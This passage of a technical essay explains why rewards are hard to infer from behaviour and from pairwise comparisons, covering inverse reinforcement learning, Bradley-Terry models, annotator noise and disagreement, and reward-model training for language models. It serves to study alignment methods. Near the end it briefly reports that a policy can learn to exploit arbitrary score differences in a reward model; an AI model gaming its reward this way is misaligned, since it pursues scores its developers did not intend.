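"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" describes a person by a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes every bias and false belief. It assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in any situation, so further observation can't add anything. Every reward is still compatible with the person's policy, because for any reward we can define a planner that ignores it and produces that policy. The operator with a gain of 1.62 may want a ratio of 1 and overestimate the cooling, or may have true beliefs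 and want a ratio of -0.62. Observing the operator on more plants does not help unless we assume something about how the operator's errors carry over from one plant to the next.

Preferring simpler explanations does not rule out silly ones, such as a planner that ignores its reward. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. A few extra lines of code that apply the planner to the reward turn any such pair into a program for the policy, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But a few lines are also enough to turn the policy into a silly pair. One such pair has a reward of zero and a planner that always outputs the policy. Another gives the person 1 point for doing whatever they do and 0 for anything else, much like the cost (u + Kx)'R(u + Kx). Both are therefore among the simplest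 explanations.

Preferring the simpler explanation also doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite. An operator who wants a cool reactor and always chooses the best action behaves exactly like one who wants a hot reactor and always chooses the worst action for that purpose. The two explanations are about equally simple, because they differ only by a minus sign on the reward and another on the rule for choosing actions.

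Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture the last step of the argument, that any explanation people would find reasonable is more complex than the silly ones. A reasonable explanation has to specify the size of each bias and explain, for instance, why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It also has to settle questions on which people disagree, such as which choices count as irrational. They offer psychological evidence for the conjecture but no proof. All their claims about simplicity also depend on the programming language, and they admit that a contrived one could make the reasonable explanation the shortest.

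The shortest program for human behaviour plausibly contains goals and a biased planner, since a list of responses to every situation would be far longer. But this would only make the reasonable explanation about as simple as the silly ones, because a silly planner could run the same program internally and ignore the reward it is given. Someone could look inside the program or the brain and call one part of it the goal, but that requires evidence beyond behaviour and a rule for deciding which part is the goal.

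### Adding assumptions and other data

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the problem is hopeless. People often agree about what someone wants and where that person has gone wrong, so they must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Researchers can build in similar assumptions. Evans and colleagues, for example, assumed that people might not plan far enough ahead or might discount the future inconsistently, and inferred these biases along with people's preferences.

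On the reactor, one assumption goes a long way. Suppose the observer assumes that the operator chooses the best gain for some belief b about the strength of the cooling. With r = 1, the gain of 2.135 then implies

q = 4.56 - 4.27/b

which allows many combinations, such as b = 1 with q = 0.29 and b = 2 with q = 2.42. Now let the same operator control a reactor whose temperature grows twice as fast, so that dx/dt = 2x + u. The operator chooses a gain of 3.61, which implies

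q = 13.03 - 14.44/b

Only b = 1.2 and q = 1 satisfy both equations, so the observer recovers both the preference and the false belief. But this works only if the operator misjudges the cooling by the same factor on both reactors and makes no other mistake. If the operator also misjudges how fast the temperature grows, the two equations have a third unknown.

Another approach is to watch the person pursue a known goal. The observer could pay the operator to minimise a cost with q = 1, work out from the observed gain of 2.135 that b = 1.2, and use that value when the operator returns to a task with an unknown cost. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a related method that learns the planner from examples, starting from the assumption that people are nearly rational. Again, the errors have to carry over between tasks, and the operator has to care about the payment.

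Asking people what they want is simpler, but in Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, speech is another form of behaviour, and a strange enough planner could explain any statement. To use the answer as evidence, the observer has to assume that people usually know their own goals and report them honestly, which is reasonable in many cases.

### Small errors in the assumed rule

Any assumption about people will be slightly wrong, so it matters whether small errors in the rule cause only small errors in the inferred reward. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Skalse and Abate worked out how far behaviour can depart from the standard rules before the inferred reward becomes faulty. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the resulting errors on a scale from 0, when the inferred and true rewards rank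 all policies identically, to 1, when the rankings are opposite.

They prove that if the observer is wrong about the environment's transition probabilities, no standard rule can guarantee an error below 0.5, however small the observer's mistake. The action in the earlier example leads to a green or a red room with equal probability. If the agent gets 1 point in either room, the action's average reward is 1. An observer who thinks the green room has a probability of 51 per cent would also calculate an average of 1 if the rewards were 99 points in the green room and -101 in the red, so those rewards fit the agent's behaviour too. But their real average is -1, so anyone who used them would avoid an action that the agent likes. With larger rewards, a smaller mistake about the probability can cause the same reversal.

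Skalse and Abate prove the same for an observer who is slightly wrong about how much the agent discounts later rewards. This matters in practice because published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

These are worst cases, and the observer can exclude some of them by restricting which rewards it considers. If rewards could not depend on which room comes up, the example would not work. On the reactor, where the cost has only two terms, an operator who overestimates the cooling by 1 per cent lowers the inferred ratio by about 5 per cent, and the error disappears as the operator's belief becomes accurate. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restrictions might avoid some of their negative results, but only if the observer still allows the true reward.

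Another of their theorems concerns small errors in the observed policy, such as those from a limited number of samples. Nearly identical behaviour can come from opposite preferences. If a noisy agent with λ = 1 prefers action A by 0.001 points, it chooses A 50.025 per cent of the time. If it prefers B by as much, it chooses A 49.975 per cent of the time. Even after four million choices, the expected share would be only one standard error from 50 per cent. If the wrong preference were inferred, the agent would stand to lose only 0.001 points per choice, but the measure ignores the overall size of rewards, so the mistake scores as a complete failure.

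Some errors are harmless. An observer who is wrong about λ, the weight that sets how random the agent's choices are, infers a reward that is off by a constant factor but still ranks policies correctly. Similarly, using the wrong beta for a language model only rescales the differences between its implied rewards. Using the wrong reference model can do more damage. If the observer thinks the reference gives an answer a probability of 1 per cent when the true figure is 0.1 per cent, that answer's implied reward is too low by 2.3 times beta.

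### Recovering a language model's training reward

With a language model, unlike a person, researchers can choose the reward, train the model on it, and then test whether they can recover it from the outputs. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Insights from the Inverse* with two small Pythia models, of 70 million and 410 million parameters. They trained each model with reinforcement learning to write less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the reward.

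To infer the reward, they paired non-toxic outputs from the trained model with toxic outputs from the model before this training. They then fitted a linear layer on a frozen language model to score the non-toxic text in each pair higher. On held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the inferred rewards identified toxicity with 84.15 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 88.52 per cent for the larger one.

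These figures are weaker evidence of recovery than they seem. The pairs already separated toxic from non-toxic text, so the method did not have to discover what the training had rewarded. A classifier fitted to such pairs could do well even if the trained model had been rewarded for something else that happened to reduce toxicity. The inferred rewards were also slightly more accurate than the original classifier, so they were not copies of it. In a simpler test with adjectives, the rank correlation between the inferred and true rewards was only 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement.

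Joselowitz and colleagues also used the inferred rewards to train new models. The table shows the probability, in per cent, that each model produces toxic text on a standard set of prompts.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | Original reward | Inferred reward | Reward inferred after poor training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 12.4 | 6.7 | 6.2 | 16.5 |
| Pythia 410M | 23.7 | 22.2 | 22.3 | 23.6 |

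For the smaller model, the inferred reward worked about as well as the original. The result for the larger model is less informative, because even the original reward barely reduced its toxicity. The last column covers cases where the original reinforcement learning had gone badly and the outputs mixed toxic and non-toxic text. For the smaller model, the reward inferred from these outputs was right only 50 per cent of the time, and training on it made the model more toxic.

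Each fit ran for 60 rounds and produced a different reward model in each. Eight of those for the smaller model performed similarly well but gave quite different scores. Some mainly penalised toxic sentences, and others mainly rewarded non-toxic ones. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength, since each version might represent a different human preference. Some of the differences may be meaningless, however, because scores of 10 for non-toxic text and 0 for toxic text would train the same model as scores of 0 and -10. A larger gap would change the training because it would outweigh more of the KL penalty.

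Unfinished training can mislead an observer just as an operator's false belief can. Suppose half of the reference model's answers are correct and half are short, independently of each other. The developers give 2 points for each quality and set beta to 1. Under the best policy, 88 per cent of answers would be correct and 88 per cent would be short. But a model can learn brevity much more easily than correctness, as Liu and colleagues found with their length penalty. If training stops when 88 per cent of answers are short and 62 per cent are correct, the implied reward is 2 points for brevity and 0.5 for correctness. An observer who assumes that training reached the best policy would conclude that the developers cared four times as much about brevity as about correctness.

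Researchers could estimate this distortion as they might with the paid operator. They could train copies of the same base model on several known rewards, measure how much of each reward shows up in the outputs, and use the results to correct what they infer from a model with an unknown reward. They would have to assume that the developers of that model used a similar training method for a similar length of time. A stricter test would have one team choose the rewards and another infer them from the outputs alone, without being told what to look for, such as toxicity or brevity.

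## What comparisons of answers reveal about a reward

An observer who infers a reward from an agent's behaviour has to make assumptions about how the agent plans, what it believes and whether its training finished. Comparisons avoid most of these assumptions, because a person only has to judge which of two results is better and doesn't have to be able to produce either one. The observer still has to assume how people's choices depend on the quality of the results.

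Comparisons can also settle questions that behaviour leaves open. On the cart, nobody could infer the weight q12 on the product of position and speed from behaviour, because it changes no gain. An engineer could instead compare two brief stretches of motion, one with the cart approaching its target and one with it moving away at the same speed. A preference for the approach means q12 is positive. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that unlimited comparisons determine the reward of every possible step if people compare fragments of any length, including an empty one with a reward of zero, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with a known noise level. This removes the ambiguity due to shaping. Developers of language models usually collect comparisons of whole answers to the same prompt, which reveal less.

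### Three answers to one prompt

Turning the Bradley-Terry formula around gives the difference in score between two answers:

s1 - s2 = log(p / (1 - p))

where p is the share of people who prefer answer 1. Suppose that C is the worst of three answers, and that people prefer B to C 73 per cent of the time and A to C 88 per cent of the time. The formula puts B about 1 point above C and A about 2 points above it. A therefore leads B by 1 point, and people should prefer it 73 per cent of the time, although nobody has compared the two. If they prefer A only 60 per cent of the time, the Bradley-Terry model is wrong for these answers.

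This works only if a chain of comparisons connects the answers. If people also compare D with E, but neither with A, B or C, the data can't be used to tell whether D is better than A. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives a stricter condition for finite data. That condition fails, for example, if one answer wins every comparison, and the best-fitting score for that answer is then infinite.

Real datasets rarely contain enough comparisons to apply the formula directly, because most pairs of answers appear only once. A reward model instead learns from similar answers to other prompts, so the rewards it recovers also depend on which answers the network treats as similar.

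### A free constant for each prompt

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for A, B and C fit the data as well as scores of -1, -2 and -3, which are each 3 lower. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, point out that this added constant can be any function of the prompt. It cancels in the formula for π*, as it did for the implied reward, so the best policy for each prompt doesn't change.

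The constant matters when developers compare scores across prompts. Suppose they send every answer scoring below zero to a human reviewer. The reviewer sees none of the three answers with the higher set of scores, and all of them with the lower set. Two policies' average scores on the same prompts are comparable because the constants cancel, but a model's average on medical questions is not comparable with its average on poems. A trained network gives each prompt a particular constant, but no comparison in its training data tests whether that constant is right.

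### The scale comes from the noise

The difference of 1 between B and C is measured relative to the noise in annotators' judgements. If more careful annotators have half as much noise, they will prefer B to C 88 per cent of the time and A to C 98 per cent of the time. The Bradley-Terry differences become 2 and 4, although the answers haven't changed. Training a policy on the new scores with the same KL weight, beta, has the same effect as training it on the old scores with half the beta.

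Annotators who never made mistakes would not reveal the reward's scale. They would always choose A over B and B over C, whether the gaps in reward were 0.01 or 100. Skalse and colleagues note that noisy comparisons therefore contain more information about the reward than perfect ones, provided the noise has the assumed form.

The amount of noise may also vary between prompts, which makes it hard to decide which improvements matter most. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) give an example with three prompts. One model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100, while a rival improves the other two answers by 0.2 each and so wins two of the three comparisons. They prove that no training method that sees only which answer people prefer can always find the best feasible model. Training does make such trade-offs. In one DPO run, the loss rose on 27 per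 cent of the validation examples they tracked while the overall loss fell.

Whitfill and Slocum therefore asked five annotators how much they would pay for the better answer, and collected more than 25,000 amounts. The annotators reported that this took 6 to 10 per cent longer than just choosing an answer. On held-out pairs, a model trained on the amounts predicted them with 55.92 per cent less squared error than one trained on choices. Some of this advantage is unsurprising, since the first model was trained on the same kind of label used in the test. The amounts were also hypothetical. Each amount still compares answers to the same prompt, so the amounts don't determine the constant that can be added to all of a prompt's rewards, but they put the differences for all prompts on one scale.

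### Two anchor judgements per answer

A reward model can also learn how much opinions about each answer vary. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study reward models that give each answer a mean reward r and a standard deviation s. This is meant to separate answers that everyone finds mediocre from answers that divide people. The choice formula becomes

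probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 = Φ((r1 - r2) / sqrt(s1² + s2²))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

Comparisons alone cannot determine unique values of r and s in this model, because doubling every r and every s leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as does adding a constant to every r. The Bradley-Terry model avoids the scaling problem only by assuming a fixed amount of noise.

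Fang and colleagues prove that two yes-or-no judgements per answer are enough to fix both quantities. Each judgement says whether the answer's quality exceeds a threshold, such as "acceptable" at τ1 or "excellent" at τ2. Let q1 and q2 be the probabilities of a yes, and let z1 and z2 be the values at which Φ equals them. Then

s = (τ2 - τ1) / (z1 - z2)

r = τ1 + s z1

If the thresholds are 0 and 1, and 84 per cent of people find an answer acceptable and 50 per cent find it excellent, then z1 = 1 and z2 = 0, so r = 1 and s = 1. If 69 per cent find another answer acceptable and 50 per cent find it excellent, then z1 = 0.5 and z2 = 0, so r is still 1 but s = 2. People comparing the two answers would choose each equally often, so the result would not show that they disagree more about the second. If the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, they also remove the free constants, much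 as the safety labels in Safe RLHF gave its cost model a fixed zero.

In the experiments on real preference data, the anchor labels came from another reward model or from DeepSeek language models acting as judges. Fang and colleagues set the thresholds at chosen quantiles of these models' scores, so the thresholds did not represent what people find acceptable. With one DeepSeek judge and the MultiPref dataset, the anchored model reached 80.4 per cent accuracy on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 73.2 per cent for the same kind of model without anchors and 71.7 per cent for Bradley-Terry. On a second benchmark, the anchored model scored 58.2 per cent, slightly below Bradley-Terry's 59.3.

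The gain on RewardBench probably comes from the extra information in the judge's labels. Identifiability alone cannot explain it, because shifting or rescaling the rewards never changes which answer ranks higher.

### When the noise model is wrong

Suppose annotators follow the Bradley-Terry formula 80 per cent of the time and pick at random the other 20 per cent. The table shows what a developer who doesn't know about the guessing would infer from unlimited comparisons of a single pair.

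| True difference | Share choosing the better answer (%) | Inferred difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 80 | 1.42 |
| 6 | 90 | 2.18 |

However bad an answer is, at least 10 per cent of choices will favour it, so the inferred difference in reward never exceeds 2.2. The inferred rewards still rank the answers correctly, but they produce the wrong policy. At beta = 1, a true difference of 6 should divide the worse answer's odds by about 400, but the inferred difference divides them by only 9.

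*What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that Bradley-Terry training converges to the closest approximation the model allows, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. Two teams that ask the same people about different pairs can therefore recover different rewards, even with unlimited data. In a simulation with 16 items, the average error in predicted preference rates fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points as the number of comparisons rose from 128 to about 131,000. When the simulated preferences broke the Bradley-Terry assumption, the error fell only from 10.2 to 6.6 points.

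The practical harm from assuming the wrong link between reward and choice varies. In *Sign-SZPO* (2025), most of the standard algorithms performed significantly worse when they assumed a logistic link and the true link was linear. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) used the Bradley-Terry model to recover simple two-dimensional distributions and found the results fairly robust to assuming the wrong type and amount of noise. A policy may be more sensitive because optimisation favours answers whose estimated reward is too high. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) learns a policy directly and leaves the link unspecified.

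### Annotators who disagree

Reward models usually combine the choices of many people. Suppose that 60 per cent of users prefer answer A by 2 points and the other 40 per cent prefer B by 6. If we can measure both groups on the same scale, B is better by 1.2 points on average. But a strong preference still counts as only one choice, so people choose A 53 per cent of the time and the reward model scores A 0.12 points higher.

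A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.12 would produce the same 53 per cent. If each person makes only one comparison, more data cannot distinguish the two populations. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise choices cannot identify hidden types of annotator, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more answers.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, attribute the single fitted reward to a "mythical user" and calculate how badly it can serve real users. They give each user utilities between 0 and 1. When two answers differ in utility by d, the user chooses the better one with log odds of kd, so a higher k means sharper choices. With one comparison per user, every method has some population for which the best policy achieves at least about k/2 times the method's average utility. At k = 5, the method therefore achieves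 at most about 40 per cent of the best policy's average utility for that population.

For standard RLHF with a limit on KL divergence, the worst-case ratio can grow exponentially with k, and it can be unbounded if the two answers in a pair are not sampled independently. Nash learning, which looks for a policy that wins at least half the time against any other allowed policy, keeps the ratio near k/2. Gölz and colleagues don't estimate how close real users come to these worst cases.

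Sometimes no reward fits the combined choices. Imagine three equally large groups with these rankings:

- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example of preferences that no reward can match. Two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Under the Bradley-Terry model, each rate implies that the preferred answer scores log 2, or 0.69 points, higher. These leads add up to 2.08 around the cycle, but for any reward they must add up to zero. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three answers the same score, so the scores don't show that everyone has a definite preference.

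They also prove that a more detailed representation of the answers lets the reward model distinguish answers that people value differently, but can reveal more preference cycles, which no reward can fit. On data about jokes and sushi, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

### Answers nobody compared

Comparisons can reveal little about a reward, just as recordings of a cart that never leaves its target reveal little about the cost its controller minimizes. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with what they call connectivity. For any two candidate reward functions, they divide the functions' average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of the functions' disagreement on the answers a policy will produce. Connectivity is the lowest such ratio over all the candidates. If it is near zero, two rewards can agree on almost every comparison and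 still differ widely on the policy's answers. For a reward that is a weighted sum of features, requiring connectivity above zero is closely related to the condition on recorded states that makes an LQR cost unique.

Four simple reward models were each trained on 10,000 pairs from a different public dataset, then tested on general instructions from UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Connectivity (× 10^-4) | Average score margin | Test accuracy (%) |
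|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 3.3 | 10.8 | 74.0 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.9 | 10.5 | 74.8 |
| SHP | 15.1 | 8.8 | 78.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 9.0 | 11.3 | 82.2 |

The two datasets with low connectivity focus on safety, and models trained on them did worse on general instructions. But the dataset with the lowest connectivity did not produce the lowest accuracy, and four datasets are too few to separate the effects of connectivity and margin. The test labels came from another reward model, so the accuracies in the table measure agreement with that model rather than with people.

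### Length and other confounded features

Comparisons can cover many answers and still fail to separate two features that always change together. Suppose that in every recorded pair, one answer has an extra correct fact and is also 100 words longer, and people choose it 73 per cent of the time. The data show only that

value of a fact + value of 100 words = 1

The comparisons fit a reward of 1 per fact and 0 per word, but they also fit 0 and 1, or 2 and -1. These rewards lead to very different behaviour because a policy can add words without adding facts. A few pairs of equally long answers would show which reward is right.

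Features that are only partly correlated can still cause trouble. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar took answers rated for truthfulness and instruction-following, and defined a reward that weighted the two ratings at one quarter and three quarters respectively. They then trained reward models on preferences generated from that reward, without showing the models the ratings. As the correlation between the two ratings in the training data rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new pairs of the same kind barely changed, from 69.3 to 67.6 per cent. On pairs where the correlation was negative, it fell from 64.5 to 57.8 per cent. The natural correlation in the full dataset is 0.63, so ordinary data already has much of this problem, and an ordinary held-out test would hardly detect it.

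The annotators' aims can also be confounded with the prompts. In HH-RLHF, people judging harmlessness wrote prompts meant to provoke harmful answers, while those judging helpfulness asked for ordinary assistance. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar trained models to predict preferences under either aim. When the aim always matched the type of prompt in the training data, accuracy on mismatched pairs of aim and prompt was just below 55 per cent, little better than guessing. Training on more mismatched pairs raised that accuracy.

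### Equally accurate reward models that disagree

In the earlier example, a reward model that values only facts and one that values only length would be equally accurate on the recorded pairs but would disagree about every padded answer. Real reward models differ in less obvious ways. Eisenstein's team found that models with nearly equal accuracy often chose different summaries as the best of 16. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared a network and a preference dataset but had separate scoring layers. Their scores for the same answers varied by more than constant offsets could explain.

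Some errors seem unrelated to anything the annotators judged. The ten reward models that Christian and colleagues tested tended to overvalue common tokens. They also gave low scores to references to some identity groups, possibly as a side effect of harmlessness training. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* suggests that paraphrases flip rankings because reward models rely on features that predict preferences in the training data but change when someone rewords the text.

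A reward model with high accuracy can also give different scores to equally good answers. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) notes that the best models agree with 94 per cent of the labels on RewardBench and 84 per cent on RewardBench 2. But a request to name a winner at Wimbledon 2019 has several equally good answers, and a reward model may prefer one of them. The paper finds that a policy can learn to exploit these differences in score. If annotators marked ties, a reward model would have direct evidence that two scores should be equal.

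### Choosing which answers to compare

Control engineers resolve ambiguity by varying the experiment, for instance with new starting states or a second plant. Developers can likewise choose which answers people compare. To separate the effect of factual correctness from that of length, they could have a language model write a short and a long version of the same correct answer, which is much easier than building a second plant. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend such targeted changes over passively collecting users' questions and the answers they receive.

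It is hard to know what to vary in the comparisons, because nobody has a complete list of the features that a large reward model might use. If a reward had ten known features, ten independent kinds of comparison would be enough.

Developers could instead use a measure of uncertainty to choose the pairs, but the evidence for this is limited. In a simulation, Pukdee and colleagues chose the rejected answers to maximise connectivity, which improved accuracy when the differences in reward were large but not when they were small. Consistently choosing very good or very bad rejected answers lowered connectivity. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) tested the popular method of selecting pairs on which several judges disagree. Over three paired runs, the average gain in a held-out judge's score was 0.023, too small and variable to show whether the method helps. The method would also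 miss mistakes that all the judges share, because they would not disagree about them.

Choosing better pairs also cannot determine the missing constant for each prompt or how much an improvement is worth. Both require anchors, stated amounts or some other kind of judgement.

Controlled edits may also produce comparisons that the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the model fits if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected answers come from independent sources. They warn that it may not fit when someone makes the preferred answer by editing the rejected one, as a developer would to isolate the effect of length. Developers can test for this by having people compare the two versions with each other and each version with a third, independently written answer. The log odds of preferring the edited version to the original should equal the edited version's log odds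 against the third answer minus the original's. If they don't, the score differences from the edited pairs are unreliable.
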